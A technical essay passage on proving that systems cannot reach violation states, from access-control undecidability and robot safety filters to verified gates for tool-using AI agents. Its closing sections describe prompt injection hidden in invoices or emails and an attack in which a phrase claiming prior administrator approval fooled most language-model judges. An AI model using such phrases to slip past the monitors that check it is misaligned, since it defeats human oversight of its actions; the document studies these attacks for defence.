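They proved that no algorithm can answer the question for every system of this kind. The proof shows how to build a Turing machine out of access rights. A Turing machine is a simple model of a general-purpose computer. It has a tape of cells with symbols on them, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a finite list of instructions. The translation works as follows:

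| Turing machine | Access table |
|---|---|
| A cell of the tape | A subject, which owns the subject for the next cell |
| The symbol in the cell | A right that the subject has to itself |
| The head's position and the machine's current state | A right that exactly one subject has to itself |
| The end of the tape used so far | A special right of the last subject to itself |
| An instruction | One command, or two if the head moves right |

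Suppose the machine has an instruction to write Y, move left and go into state p when it reads X in state q. The matching command takes two neighbouring subjects and tests whether the right-hand one has the rights q and X to itself. If so, the command deletes both rights, then gives Y to the right-hand subject and p to the left-hand one. When the head moves right beyond the used part of the tape, a command creates a new subject. At most one command can change the table at any moment, so the table simulates the machine exactly.

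The right that represents the machine's final state therefore leaks if and only if the machine reaches that state. Alan Turing's work in the 1930s implies that no algorithm can predict, for every machine, whether this will happen. An algorithm that detected every possible leak would make that prediction, so it can't exist either. Harrison and colleagues add that whether a right can leak may be undecidable even for a single, fixed set of commands, if those commands imitate a machine that can run any program.

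The construction is artificial. *Weird Machines in Transport Layer Security* (2026) cites a remark to that effect from Matt Bishop's textbook on computer security, but argues that software for encrypted web connections provides memory, arithmetic, conditions and loops because its job requires them. The theorem matters even if a company's permissions don't resemble a Turing machine, because it means that no tool can accept any set of commands and always give the right answer.

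The theorem doesn't rule out a proof for a particular system. Harrison and colleagues compare the problem to ambiguity in the grammars of programming languages. No algorithm can recognise every unambiguous grammar, but designers can still write a grammar and prove it unambiguous. A search through all sequences of commands will eventually find a leak if one exists, but it may never end if none does. *Towards a Uniform Framework for Dynamic Analysis of Access Control Models* (2017) describes tools that steer the search towards sequences likely to leak a right. These tools are good at finding leaks, but finding none proves no more than a bounded search would.

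### Cases that an algorithm can decide

Safety becomes decidable if each command makes only one basic change. Commands in this model can test only whether rights are present, never whether they are absent, so deleting things does not enable new commands. A single command also can't both create a subject and give it rights, so all new subjects start out alike and one is enough. Harrison and colleagues conclude that the shortest leak needs at most

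g(|S| + 1)(|O| + 1) + 1

commands, where g is the number of kinds of rights, |S| the number of subjects and |O| the number of objects. With 3 kinds of rights, 10 subjects and 20 objects, that makes 694. A bounded search up to this length would be a complete proof.

Thirty years later, Tripunitara and Li (2006), in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, found a mistake in this argument, which several textbooks had copied. Suppose a user has a right at the start, loses it and gets it back. By the definition above, the last step is a leak, because it enters a right that the cell did not contain just before. This leak requires the deletion, so one can't ignore deletions. Tripunitara and Li prove that the problem remains decidable, with a somewhat larger bound.

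They also question the definition. People usually want to know whether anyone can gain a right they did not have at the start, and under that definition the original argument is correct. In the payment system, that definition counts it as a violation if a clerk newly gains the right to approve, but not if a manager gets the right back after returning from leave, which the original definition does count.

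The restriction to one change per command is too severe for most real systems, as Harrison and colleagues admit. Even creating a file and recording its owner takes two changes. If commands can make several changes but can't create anything, the table has finitely many states, as it must on a real computer with limited memory, and safety is decidable again. But the problem is then PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems that can be solved with memory polynomial in the size of the input, and all known methods take exponential time in the worst case.

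Other restrictions make the problem much easier. *Foundational Results*, a chapter of Bishop's textbook, notes that in 1976 Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a system in which safety can be decided in time proportional to the system's size. Now known as the take-grant model, it has fixed rules for how rights can spread, so deciding safety is essentially a matter of checking whether suitable connections exist in a network.

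In *Safety Analysis in the NGAC Model*, Tan, Davies and colleagues (2025) study Next Generation Access Control (NGAC), a model published by the American National Standards Institute. They represent its state as a network in which a user can access a resource if a suitable path connects them. Commands add or remove parts of the network, and the system is safe if no sequence of commands gives anyone new access. The researchers assume that only finitely many users, resources and attributes can ever exist and that each command makes one change.

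Even then, deciding safety is coNP-complete. If a system is unsafe, a short sequence of commands is enough to prove it, but a safe system may have no short proof of safety, and most computer scientists believe that some have none. The argument uses the problem of colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two neighbours match. Tan and colleagues build a path with one stage for each point, where the path must pass through red, green or blue. Constraints rule out giving neighbours the same colour, so a complete path exists if and only if a valid colouring does.

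If the constraints involve n possible connections, trying every combination means examining 2ⁿ of them. A faster algorithm examines at most about 1.45ⁿ. For 50 connections, that is about 120 million combinations instead of about a quadrillion. The algorithm is slowest when many attributes are mutually exclusive, such as "prepares paychecks" and "authorises paychecks". This is a practical weakness, because careful companies adopt such rules to stop one person from both approving a payment and making it.

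### Counting without a limit

Reachability is decidable for some systems with infinitely many states. A Petri net consists of places that hold tokens and operations that remove tokens from some places and add them to others. Each token could be a payment request, with one place for requests awaiting a check and another for those ready to pay. The number of tokens has no limit. Ernst Mayr proved in 1981 that an algorithm can decide whether a net can reach a given arrangement of tokens. Ordinary nets can't test whether a place is empty. If they could, they could simulate a Turing machine, and reachability would be undecidable.

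In 2021 Jérôme Leroux and, independently, Wojciech Czerwiński and Łukasz Orlikowski completed the proof that the problem is Ackermann-complete, so the time it takes in the worst case can grow about as fast as the Ackermann function. That function's values at (1, 2), (2, 2) and (3, 2) are 4, 7 and 29, and its value at (4, 2) has 19,729 digits.

Petri nets can still be useful for safety. Many constraints only require checking whether a forbidden place can ever hold at least one token, regardless of what the other places hold. This problem, called coverability, is still exponentially hard in the worst case, but that is far below Ackermann complexity. Practical nets are also rarely the worst case. *Model Checking Contest, Results for 2026* (Kordon, Dal Zilio and colleagues, 2026) reports that the tool Tapaal gave 59,190 correct answers to reachability questions about 1,953 nets. There were 32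 such questions for each net, so Tapaal answered about 95% of them correctly.

### Working within the limits

Designers can avoid the worst cases by restricting the rules. If only an administrator can create accounts, and nobody can pass on the right to approve, anyone can check the answer to the company's question about clerks by hand. The company loses some flexibility, since a manager who falls ill can't appoint a deputy, but it no longer depends on a search that may not finish.

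If the rules have to stay flexible, the designer can over-approximate, commonly by assuming that nobody ever loses a right and calculating every right each person could accumulate. The calculation is fast because the set of rights only grows. Spera's model, in which AI agents never lose a capability, has the same form, and "Keeping a tool-using AI agent out of violation states" discusses which policies for agents are decidable. The method can give false alarms. A clerk who gives up the right to pay and then becomes a manager would appear to hold that right and a manager's rights at once.

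Ignoring the loss of rights is safe only if nothing in the system depends on a right being absent. In the check-then-pay example, the violation occurs because an approval is missing. A designer who left out "revoke" because it only takes something away would find just three reachable states in the unrepaired system and wrongly declare it safe. A correct over-approximation has to allow for the approval being either still in force or gone.

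Another option is to limit the length of the traces searched. A report that no leak occurs within 20 commands is useful as long as it states the number. The result becomes a full proof if the system itself enforces the limit. For example, the payment program could close each request after 20 operations and refuse any more. A search to that depth would then cover everything that can happen to a request, provided no operation can reopen it.

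## Proving unreachability for vehicles, robots and other continuous systems

A moving car keeps moving even if nobody does anything, unlike a payment record, which changes only when somebody performs an operation. The car can therefore satisfy a safety constraint now even though it can no longer avoid violating it a second later.

Suppose a car drives towards a wall at 20 m/s (72 km/h), and its brakes can slow it by at most 8 m/s². Its stopping distance is the square of its speed divided by twice the deceleration, which is 400/16 = 25 m. If braking starts half a second late, the car covers another 10 m first and needs 35 m. At 20 m from the wall, the car still satisfies the constraint of not hitting anything, but even with immediate full braking it will hit the wall at about 9 m/s.

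### Failure, unavoidable failure and safety

The car's state consists of its distance p from the wall and its speed v towards it. Control engineers divide such states with the help of three sets:

- The *failure set* is their name for the violation set. Here it contains every state in which p is below zero.
- The *unavoidable-failure set* contains every state from which the car will enter the failure set whatever its controller does. Besides the failure set itself, it includes every state in which p is less than v²/16.
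- The *maximal safe set* contains all the other states. From each of them, some way of driving keeps the car out of the wall forever.

At 20 m from the wall, the maximal safe set includes speeds up to 17.9 m/s, or 14.3 m/s if braking starts half a second late. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) uses the same example with a robot. A robot that checks only its distance from obstacles overlooks the states in which it hasn't collided but can no longer stop in time.

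### Avoidable and unreachable violations

A car 30 m from the wall at 20 m/s is in the maximal safe set, since full braking would stop it with 5 m to spare. The violation is *avoidable* but not unreachable, because the driver can also accelerate. The difference is who chooses the commands. A disturbance is anything that affects the motion but isn't chosen by the controller, such as wind or a slippery road.

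As before, a violation is unreachable if no sequence of commands can lead to it, but here this must hold for every disturbance as well. A violation is avoidable if some way of choosing the commands keeps the system out of the failure set for every disturbance.

To make an avoidable violation unreachable, an engineer has to constrain how the system chooses its commands. Suppose the car brakes automatically as soon as its distance from the wall falls to its stopping distance, and the driver can't override this. The wall is then unreachable from every state in the maximal safe set.

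A component that does this is called a safety filter. Like the gate on "pay", it blocks unsafe actions, but the gate can just refuse a payment, whereas a car that receives no command keeps rolling and hits the wall. The filter therefore has to issue a safe command of its own at the edge of the maximal safe set, because waiting until the edge of the failure set would be too late. A common design passes on the original command if it is safe and otherwise substitutes the closest safe one.

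### Propagating a set of states

If the controller is fixed, a program can follow all the possible motions at once:

1. Enclose the initial states in a simple shape, such as a box that gives a range for each variable.
2. Compute a new box that contains every state the system can reach in the next short interval, under every allowed disturbance.
3. Check whether the box overlaps the failure set.
4. If it doesn't, repeat from the new box until the end of the period under study.

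All cars that start 30 to 31 m from the wall at 19 to 20 m/s and brake fully are 14 to 16 m away after one second, moving at 11 to 12 m/s. After two seconds, they are 6 to 9 m away, moving at 3 to 4 m/s. They all stop within another metre, so none hits the wall.

The box after one second also contains the state "16 m away at 12 m/s", which no car can be in. A car moving at 12 m/s must have started at 20 m/s, so it is at most 15 m away. This extra state does no harm, but such errors can accumulate. Suppose a system rotates every state by 45 degrees per step, and the initial states form a square with sides of 1 m. The smallest upright box around the rotated square has sides of about 1.41 m. In the next step, the program rotates this whole box and encloses it in a larger one. After eight steps, the true square is back where it started, but the box has sides of 16 m.

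The boxes form an over-approximation, so a run without overlaps is a proof for the period under study, but an overlap may be a false alarm. Engineers can reduce false alarms by splitting the initial box into smaller ones, which takes more computation, or by using shapes that can tilt. One such shape is the zonotope, which is symmetric, has flat sides and can be rotated without introducing error.

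### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

Propagation tests one controller. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability instead computes the maximal safe set, by treating safety as a game. The controller tries to keep the system as far from failure as possible, and the disturbance tries to push it in. The value of a state x is the smallest margin that ever occurs when both sides play as well as they can:

W(x) = inf over disturbance strategies, sup over controls, of min over time of c(x(t)).

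Here c is the margin at a single moment, such as the distance from the wall. The disturbance makes the result as small as it can ("inf"), and the controller makes it as large as it can ("sup"). The maximal safe set contains the states where W is at least zero.

Without disturbances, W = p − v²/16 for a car approaching the wall. At 20 m/s, W is −5 for a car 20 m away and 5 for a car 30 m away. If a wet road can reduce braking by up to 3 m/s², the formula becomes W = p − v²/10, and W for the second car falls to −10.

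The disturbance may depend on the controller's current command, but not on later ones. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) notes that this gives the disturbance an information advantage. Real wind doesn't respond to steering, so the assumption is conservative.

For most systems nobody can write down W as a formula, so a program computes it backward in time:

1. Lay a grid over the state space and set W at each point to the current margin c.
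2. For each point, find the command that leads to the best value one short step later, against the worst disturbance.
3. Replace W with that value, or with c if c is smaller, since the smallest margin over time can't exceed the present one.
4. Repeat until the values stop changing.

At 20 m and 20 m/s, the value starts at 20 and falls to −5 as the calculation extends further into the future. The result also shows which command to give in each state, so a safety filter can use it directly.

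The grid grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 points per variable, the car needs 10,000 points, a system with six variables needs a trillion, and a drone with twelve needs 10²⁴. Derajić puts the practical limit at about five or six variables. Each new arrangement of obstacles also requires a new calculation, and even small calculations take seconds to minutes, which is too slow for a robot exploring a building.

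Derajić therefore trains neural networks to approximate W, for systems with up to 13 variables. A small error near the boundary can make an unsafe state look safe, so the approximation doesn't have W's guarantee. The network's design restores part of that guarantee. The network learns only a non-negative amount to subtract from the measured distance to the nearest obstacle, so it can't classify a state inside a detected obstacle as safe, whatever its errors.

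### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate avoids computing the reachable set. It is a function B of the state that separates the reachable states from the failure set. *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates* (2020) gives three conditions:

1. B is at most zero in every initial state.
2. B is above zero in every failure state.
3. Wherever B equals zero, its rate of change along the system's motion is negative.

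For the system to get from an initial state to a failure state, B would have to rise from zero or below to above zero. Because the motion is continuous, B would have to pass through zero on the way up, and the third condition rules that out. The statement "B is at most zero" therefore serves as an inductive invariant. If there are disturbances, the third condition must hold for all of them.

For example, let x be the temperature error of a tank in degrees. The error shrinks by itself, but a disturbance d, always between −1 and 1, also acts on it, so x′ = −x + d, where x′ is the rate of change of x. The error starts between −1.5 and 1.5, and the system fails if the error reaches 2 or −2. One candidate for B is x² − 2.25.

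1. In every initial state, x² is at most 1.5² = 2.25, so B is at most zero.
2. In every failure state, x² is at least 4, so B is at least 1.75.
3. The rate of change of B is 2x·x′ = −2x² + 2xd. Where B equals zero, x is 1.5 or −1.5, so the first term is −4.5 and the second is at most 3. The sum is at most −1.5.

All three conditions hold, so the failure is unreachable for all time, and the proof didn't follow a single trajectory.

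Finding a suitable B is the hard part. If the disturbance could be as large as 1.5, the rate of change could be zero where B equals zero, and the third condition would fail. The system would still be safe, because a different function, B = x² − 3, satisfies all three. Failing to find a certificate doesn't show that the system is unsafe, as *Barrier Certificates Revisited* (2013) points out.

Computers usually search for B among polynomials, but B can also be a neural network, as in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026). A proof must then cover whole regions of states, because a network that satisfies the conditions at a million sampled points may still violate them between those points.

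A related tool, the control barrier function, is for systems whose commands haven't been chosen yet. It requires only that in each state at least one available command keeps the system from approaching the boundary too fast, and a safety filter then picks such a command. If no available command meets the requirement, many filters relax it so that they can still output a command. The guarantee doesn't cover those moments, so an engineer should log them.

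### When the controller is a neural network

A neural network can replace the rule "brake fully at the stopping distance" with thousands of learned numbers. The property to be proved stays the same, but the second step of set propagation becomes much harder. For each box of states, the program must work out every command the network might output, usually by passing ranges of values through it layer by layer, and then move the states forward under all those commands. The two sources of error compound, because a box that is too large produces too wide a range of commands, which makes the next box even larger.

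An annual competition tests the limits of this approach. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes four tools and 12 benchmark problems. The networks in these problems have fewer than 1,000 neurons and at most five hidden layers, far smaller than a language model. The table shows how long three of the tools took on some of the problems.

| Problem | Network | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
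|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car keeps its distance when the car ahead brakes | 5 layers of 20 neurons | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Robot avoids an obstacle and reaches a goal, standard training | 2 layers of 64 | 412 s | 135 s | not proved |
| The same, with training for robustness | 2 layers of 64 | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
| Drone with 12 state variables rises to a set height and stays there | 3 layers of 64 | 33 s | 3,466 s | not proved |
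| Spacecraft keeps to a speed limit while docking | 2 layers of 256 | not proved | no result | not proved |

The drone has twice as many variables as a Hamilton-Jacobi grid can normally handle, yet CORA took only half a minute. Its task was easier because it followed one controller for five seconds from a limited set of starting states. CROWN-Reach split that set into 1,024 pieces and took almost an hour. JuliaReach could prove the result only for a starting range one hundredth as wide in each variable.

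The spacecraft problem remains unsolved. The controller seems to work in simulations, but the reachable set that CORA calculates "explodes over time". Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the form of the constraint, a speed limit that depends on the distance from the other craft.

The robot results are the most useful for designers. During the robust training, the network learned from sets of nearby states instead of single points, and CORA could then verify it about 180 times faster. Designers who want a proof later should probably consider this when choosing a training method.

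Small details of the formal model can reverse the result of a verification. Three tools proved that a network controls a pendulum correctly if it updates its command every 0.05 seconds. The fourth tool, immrax, models networks as reacting continuously, and under that assumption it found a starting state from which the same network fails.

In another problem, networks advise a pilot how to avoid a second aircraft, and the pilot can follow the advice with different accelerations. With an initial descent of 22.5 feet per second, the tools proved that the aircraft stay apart if the pilot always chooses the middle acceleration. The aircraft come too close if the pilot always chooses the acceleration that brings them closer together, which a proof covering only the middle acceleration would miss.

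### Repairing a controller that fails verification

If verification fails, the designer still has no safe controller. Training another one and hoping that it passes can take many attempts. König, Marton and colleagues (2026), in *VESPA*, use the failed proof to guide further training instead. Their controllers are decision trees, which choose a command through a series of tests such as "is the cart's speed above 0.3?". Each possible series of answers corresponds to a box of states with a single command, so a program can divide a box of states exactly where the command changes. The method has four steps:

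1. Propagate the initial states until a box leaves the safe region or the period ends.
2. If a box leaves the safe region, trace it back to an earlier region from which the tree can still learn to avoid the failure.
3. Train the tree further, starting about half of the practice runs in such regions.
4. Verify the new tree, keep it if it does well enough, and repeat.

In one test, the tree has to balance a pole on a moving cart for 200 steps, keeping the pole within 12 degrees of upright and the cart on its track. The original trees were provably safe for 63.8 steps on average, and the repaired ones for at least 92.7. The same training without the traced-back regions reached 85.2 steps. The verifier proved no tree safe for all 200 steps, mostly because it ran out of memory. The repaired trees also did worse at the ordinary task, averaging 423 points out of 500 instead of 496.

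The method did better on the second test, in which a car has to swing back and forth to get out of a valley, and "safe" means reaching the top within 200 steps. None of the original trees met this deadline from every starting position. The method produced a tree with a complete proof in 53 of 60 runs, compared with 46 of 60 for training without the traced-back regions. The median verification took 23 seconds for the car and 180 seconds for the pole.

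König and colleagues also selected six trees with almost perfect scores on the pole task, but could not prove any of them safe for 200 steps. For one tree, they sampled 100 million starting states and found 12 that led to a failure. Testing 1,000 random starting states would have had about a one in 8,000 chance of finding a failure.

### When worst-case assumptions leave too little room

All of these proofs depend on a bound for the disturbance, and a cautious bound can make a system useless. *Control Barrier--Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026) notes that larger bounds "shrink the certified safe set". If the designer of the braking car assumes that ice might cancel 6 of the 8 m/s² of braking for the whole stop, the car needs 100 m to stop from 20 m/s and could hardly drive in a city. The mathematics doesn't supply the right bound. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust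 Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) describes methods that learn how the worst disturbance would behave, but the designer still prescribes what that disturbance may do.

One reply is to limit the disturbance's total effect, as well as or instead of its size at each moment. Suppose patches of ice can cancel all braking, but only for half a second in total. A bound on each moment separately has to allow for the brakes never working, so no distance from the wall is safe. With a limit on the total, the worst case is that the ice comes first, while the car is fastest, and 35 m is enough. *LEAP-CBF* (2026) develops a safety filter on this principle. In the simulation runs shown, the new filter avoided collisions, while filters based on the usual bounds sometimes did not. The comparison favours the new filter, because the disturbances stayed within its limit on the total but exceeded the usual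 bounds at some moments. However, gusts and patches of ice often do behave like this.

Another reply is to protect some constraints less strictly than others. Mballo, Lee and Tomlin (2025), in *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Framework with Soft Constraints for Safety-Critical Systems*, distinguish hard constraints, which the system must never break, from soft ones, which it may break for a limited time. States that break only a soft constraint are unwanted rather than illegal, like an overbooked flight before boarding. The method adds the remaining time allowance to the state as a variable, which decreases while the system is breaking a soft constraint.

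Their main example is an airliner that has lost all engine power and must land in uncertain wind. Its speed must stay between 61 m/s, where it would stall, and 83 m/s. The recommended range, 66 to 78 m/s, is a soft constraint. From heights above about 22 m, a safe landing is possible only if the pilot is allowed to leave the recommended range for a while. If that range were a hard constraint, the analysis would wrongly conclude that the airliner could not land safely from those heights.

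The extra variable enlarges the grid, which grew from 90,000 points to 18 million in a simpler landing example with two variables. For any allowance above zero, Mballo and colleagues also replaced an exact error bound with one that takes less computation but might fail in a very small part of the state space. The sets computed this way therefore fall slightly short of the theory's guarantee.

The designer can also measure the disturbance instead of guessing it. *Robust Operational Space Control with Conformal Disturbance Bounds for Safe Redundant Manipulation* (2026) does this for a robot arm that must not cross a line. The controller estimates the disturbance as the arm moves and adjusts the bound according to the estimate's recent errors. The arm stayed behind the line with less unnecessary caution than under fixed bounds, while a filter that ignored the disturbance let it cross. But the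 adjusted bound holds only with 90% confidence, so the guarantee is statistical. "Bounding the risk when the transitions are known only from data" covers such guarantees.

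## Keeping a tool-using AI agent out of violation states

Verification tools already fail on some small neural networks, so nobody can prove what a language model will write. But a language model affects a payment system only through its tools, and engineers can prove properties of those tools.

In this section, the company has an AI agent handle its payment requests. The record again has two facts, *approved* and *paid*. The agent has three tools, for reading an invoice, asking a manager for approval, and paying. Only a manager can approve a request or revoke an approval.

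### Why the guarantee belongs at the tool interface

A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens. At each point it gives every possible token a score, and ordinary sampling picks token i with probability

e^(zᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ),

where zᵢ is the token's score. This is never zero, however low the score. The agent can therefore write a call to "pay" at any moment, whatever its instructions are. Training and instructions make a bad call less likely, but they leave the violation reachable. Some sampling settings discard the least likely tokens, but the model's own scores determine which ones, so nothing guarantees that the forbidden call is among them.

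Masking prevents the model from generating calls to forbidden tools. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that sets a token's probability to zero if the token can lead only to forbidden tool names. Names such as "book_flight" and "book_train" share their first tokens, which the system masks only if both tools are forbidden. The system restricts each argument separately as the model writes the call, so the model can still combine two acceptable arguments into an unacceptable call. The system therefore also checks the finished call. Masking requires access to the token probabilities, and the researchers used it only on models with openly available weights.

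A gate that blocks tool calls before they run works with any model. A proof can leave out the language model and assume that the agent may propose any call at any time. If the gate lets "pay" through only while an approval is in force, no unapproved payment can take place. Because the assumption covers everything a real agent might propose, the proof still holds if the company switches to another model. It also holds under prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the agent reads, such as an invoice.

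The proof covers only what passes through the tools. If the agent falsely tells a supplier that a payment is on its way, the payment gate won't stop the message, because no payment request reaches the gate.

### Checking one decision before the agent runs

Designers can find many errors before the agent starts. The simplest checks examine whether the policy permits a single request. Cedar, the policy language behind the AWS gateway, uses rules that permit or forbid an action depending on who requests it and on facts such as the amount. A solver can search all possible requests for one that the rules wrongly permit or forbid.

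Suppose the company's rule is "permit a payment if the request is approved or the amount is below 50 euros". The designer asks the solver whether this can permit an unapproved payment, and it returns an unapproved request for 49 euros as an example. Google's verifier for CEL, a language for short conditions, deals with similar questions, such as whether a condition holds for every port number. The condition "the port is over 1024 or at most 80" fails for ports 81 to 1024, but tests with the common ports 80 and 8080 would both have passed.

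Such a check covers every possible request, but only one at a time. It would have missed the violation in which one operation switches on test mode and another makes a test payment, because each request is acceptable by itself.

### Checking sequences before the agent runs

Many agents follow a workflow that a programmer laid out as a graph, with a node for each step and an edge to each possible next step. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that extracts this graph from programs written in four common frameworks. The tool then combines the graph with a small automaton for each rule, as the monitor for the payment rule ran alongside the record.

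Suppose the payment agent's workflow goes from "start" to "read invoice" to "choose route". One route leads through "manager approves" to "pay" and "end". The other, a shortcut for small amounts, leads directly to "pay". The monitor begins in "no approval in force". A search explores pairs of a node and a monitor state. On the first route, it reaches "pay" with the monitor in "approval in force". On the shortcut, it reaches "pay" with the monitor in "alarm", and the tool can report the path from "start" through "read invoice" and "choose route" to "pay". Six nodes and three monitor states make at most 18 pairs, so the search takes no noticeable time.

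Agentproof follows every edge in the graph, including those the language model might never choose. This over-approximates the agent's behaviour, so the tool misses no violation in the graph but can raise false alarms. Its guarantee depends on the graph being accurate. In the LangGraph framework, the tool identifies a human approval step by the word "human" in the step's name. If the program changes its own workflow while running, someone has to repeat the check.

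The wording of the rules needs care too. Agentproof offers seven forms of rule, and one example, for software releases, is "deploy, then eventually approve". The automaton for this form raises an alarm only if a second deployment comes before an approval, so a workflow that deploys once without any approval passes. Even with a stricter automaton, the rule would allow approval to come after the release. Another check in the same tool suits "pay only after approval" better. It deletes all human steps from the graph and tests whether a path to "pay" still exists. If one does, the agent can pay without a human.

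Xavier and colleagues tested the tool on 18 workflows that they had written to include typical mistakes. Five had structural defects, such as a dead-end step, and ten had no human step. These numbers are therefore weak evidence of how common such defects are in real software.

Other agents make a new plan for each task instead of following a fixed workflow. CaMeL, Google DeepMind's defence against prompt injection, uses two language models. The first sees only the user's request and writes a plan as a short Python program. The second reads emails and other untrusted text, but it has no tools and can only supply values for the plan, such as an address. A malicious email can therefore change a value but not the plan. CaMeL labels each value with its source and checks the labels whenever the plan calls a tool.

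Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, add a check of the whole plan before it runs:

1. A program translates the plan into a machine with finitely many states. At a loop, the machine may always either go round again or leave, so the number of repetitions doesn't matter.
2. The program labels each state with the tool the plan calls there, the tools it has already called, and the arguments that come from untrusted sources. The labels for past calls are latches.
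3. The model checker nuXmv tests whether the machine obeys the rules, which are formulas in temporal logic.
4. If it doesn't, the program turns the violating trace into written feedback, and the first language model revises the plan.

In one example, the plan reads a chat channel, has the second model find Bob's email address in the messages, and emails that address. The rule requires the recipient to come from a trusted source. Anyone in the channel could have written the address, so the plan fails the check before the agent calls any tools.

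Some facts are not available that early, such as who can read a shared file when the agent sends it, so CaMeL's own checks still have to run when the agent calls its tools. CaMeLoT fully reproduced 22 of CaMeL's 28 security policies. The researchers also ran both systems on 97 tasks from AgentDojo, a test of agents under prompt injection, but without the attacks. In 22 tasks, both systems allowed a plan that didn't do what the user wanted. They made the same decision in 59 of the other 75.

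Checking a whole plan can handle liveness rules, which no gate can. In a second experiment, an agent investigates security alerts, and one rule is that every ticket it opens must eventually be resolved or passed on. CaMeLoT can verify this because it can inspect the entire plan. It caught all seven deliberately faulty plans, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers expected this difference because they had chosen rules that CaMeL can't express. The check shows that every path through the plan includes a step to resolve the ticket or pass it on, but it can't show that the ticket system will be working when the agent reaches that step.

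### What a gate can enforce

A gate's decision can depend only on what has already happened and the next proposed action. In 2000 Fred Schneider showed that a monitor that watches a program and stops it when necessary can enforce only safety properties. If no finite trace breaks a rule, the monitor never reaches a point where it should stop the program.

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) extends this result to AI agents whose actions can't be undone. In this theory, a gate receives each proposed action before it takes effect and allows it, blocks it or substitutes another. A good gate is *sound*, meaning that no sequence of proposals, however malicious, leads to a violation, and *transparent*, meaning that it never interferes with an agent whose proposals all obey the rule.

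Ray proves that, for any rule that at least one trace satisfies, a gate with both qualities exists exactly when

- the rule is a safety property, and
- the gate can determine, for every finite history, whether that history has already broken the rule.

If both conditions hold, the gate tracks the history and blocks only the actions that would break the rule. If the rule is not a safety property, some infinite trace breaks it even though every finite prefix of that trace could still have continued legally. At each step, a transparent gate has to allow the next action because the agent might still continue legally, so the gate lets the entire forbidden trace through.

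Ray's example is the rule "every payment is eventually confirmed". When the agent proposes a payment, the gate can't determine whether a confirmation will follow. If it allows the payment, the agent may never confirm it, and the money will already be gone. If it blocks the payment, it may stop an agent that would have confirmed it. A more powerful monitor, called an edit automaton, could hold the payment back and release it together with the confirmation. That doesn't work if the agent needs the result of the payment, such as a transaction number, before it can confirm. The company can avoid the problem by changing the rule to "no payment without a prior confirmation", which is a safety property that a gate can enforce.

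Ray also considers whether a program can analyse a set of rules in advance, for example to check whether they can ever block anything. No program can do this for every set of rules that uses two counters which can rise, fall and be compared with zero, because two such counters are enough to simulate any computer. Spending limits avoid this problem if their counters only rise. With a limit of 10,000 euros per supplier per day, all totals above 10,000 have the same effect, so the analysis needs only finitely many values. The number of suppliers is unlimited, but the rule treats each one separately, so the analysis only needs to follow one.

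Ray proves that a program can decide such questions using memory polynomial in the size of the rules. Besides spending limits, the class includes "authenticate before access" and "send nothing after the user revokes access". The rules may compare a counter only with fixed numbers. "Never pay a supplier more than the value of the goods received" compares two rising counters, whose difference can rise and fall, and this can bring back the original difficulty. A gate can still enforce this rule because it only has to evaluate the next payment, but there may be no program that can analyse every set of such rules beforehand.

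### Events that the gate cannot refuse

Ray's theorem assumes that blocking an action is always safe, which is true if nothing happens except what the agent does. But "every payment is confirmed within 24 hours" is also a safety property, and a gate that blocks actions cannot keep the deadline from passing.

Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham developed the theory for such cases in the 1980s, under the name supervisory control. They divide events into controllable ones, which a supervisor can refuse, and uncontrollable ones, which it can't. Let L be the set of all finite histories the system can produce, K the histories that the supervisor intends to allow, and Σᵤ the uncontrollable events. The supervisor can keep the system within K only if

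KΣᵤ ∩ L ⊆ K.

If an uncontrollable event can follow an allowed history, the resulting history must also be allowed. If it isn't, the gate has to block an earlier event.

In this example, the agent schedules a payment instead of paying directly, and the bank carries it out later. The formal model has three bits, all 0 at the start. The first is 1 while an approval is in force, the second is 1 while a payment is scheduled, and the third is the latch for an unapproved payment.

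| Event | Possible when | Effect | Can the gate refuse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A manager approves | always | first bit becomes 1 | no |
| A manager revokes | always | first bit becomes 0 | no |
| The agent schedules | always | second bit becomes 1 | yes |
| The bank pays | second bit is 1 | latch becomes 1 if the first bit is 0; second bit becomes 0 | no |

Letting the agent schedule a payment only while an approval is in force doesn't rule out a violation, because the manager can revoke the approval before the bank pays. We can find what the gate has to refuse by working backward from the violation. In state 010, a payment is scheduled without an approval, and the bank can cause the violation at once. In state 110, the manager can revoke the approval, which leads to 010. No uncontrollable event leads into these two states from outside, so the calculation ends there. "Schedule" always leads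 to one of them, so the gate would have to refuse it every time.

These states are like those in which the car hasn't hit the wall but is no longer guaranteed to stop in time. The manager and the bank play the role of the wind. Refusing every payment would defeat the agent's purpose, so the company has to change the system, for example by arranging with the bank that revoking an approval also cancels the scheduled payment. The manager's revocation then moves the system from 110 to 000, and the obvious gate is enough to prevent violations.

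MENTOR treats tool use as a game in which the agent chooses the calls and the environment chooses their results. It blocks any call after which the environment could make a violation unavoidable, even if the call itself breaks no rule.

### When a language model judges the condition

So far, the gate could look up whether each condition was true. But some conditions aren't recorded in any variable, such as whether an email contains personal data. The gate may have to rely on a language model to judge these, and a proof then covers only the emails that the model marks as containing personal data.

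A judge can miss a violation or raise a false alarm. Ray shows that any fixed body of information sets a best possible trade-off between misses and false alarms. Adjusting the judge's threshold or combining several judges that see the same information can't improve on it. Misses also add up over many attempts, as they did for the language model that judged approvals. With a miss rate of 2% and 50 independent attempts at a violation, the chance that the judge misses at least one is 64%. "Bounding the risk when the transitions are known only from data" covers how to certify such a rate from logs.

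An attacker can also influence the judge. When Ray added a short phrase to the text the judges saw, claiming that an administrator had already approved the action, the miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges. A phrase in the text would not affect a gate that looks up the approval in a database.

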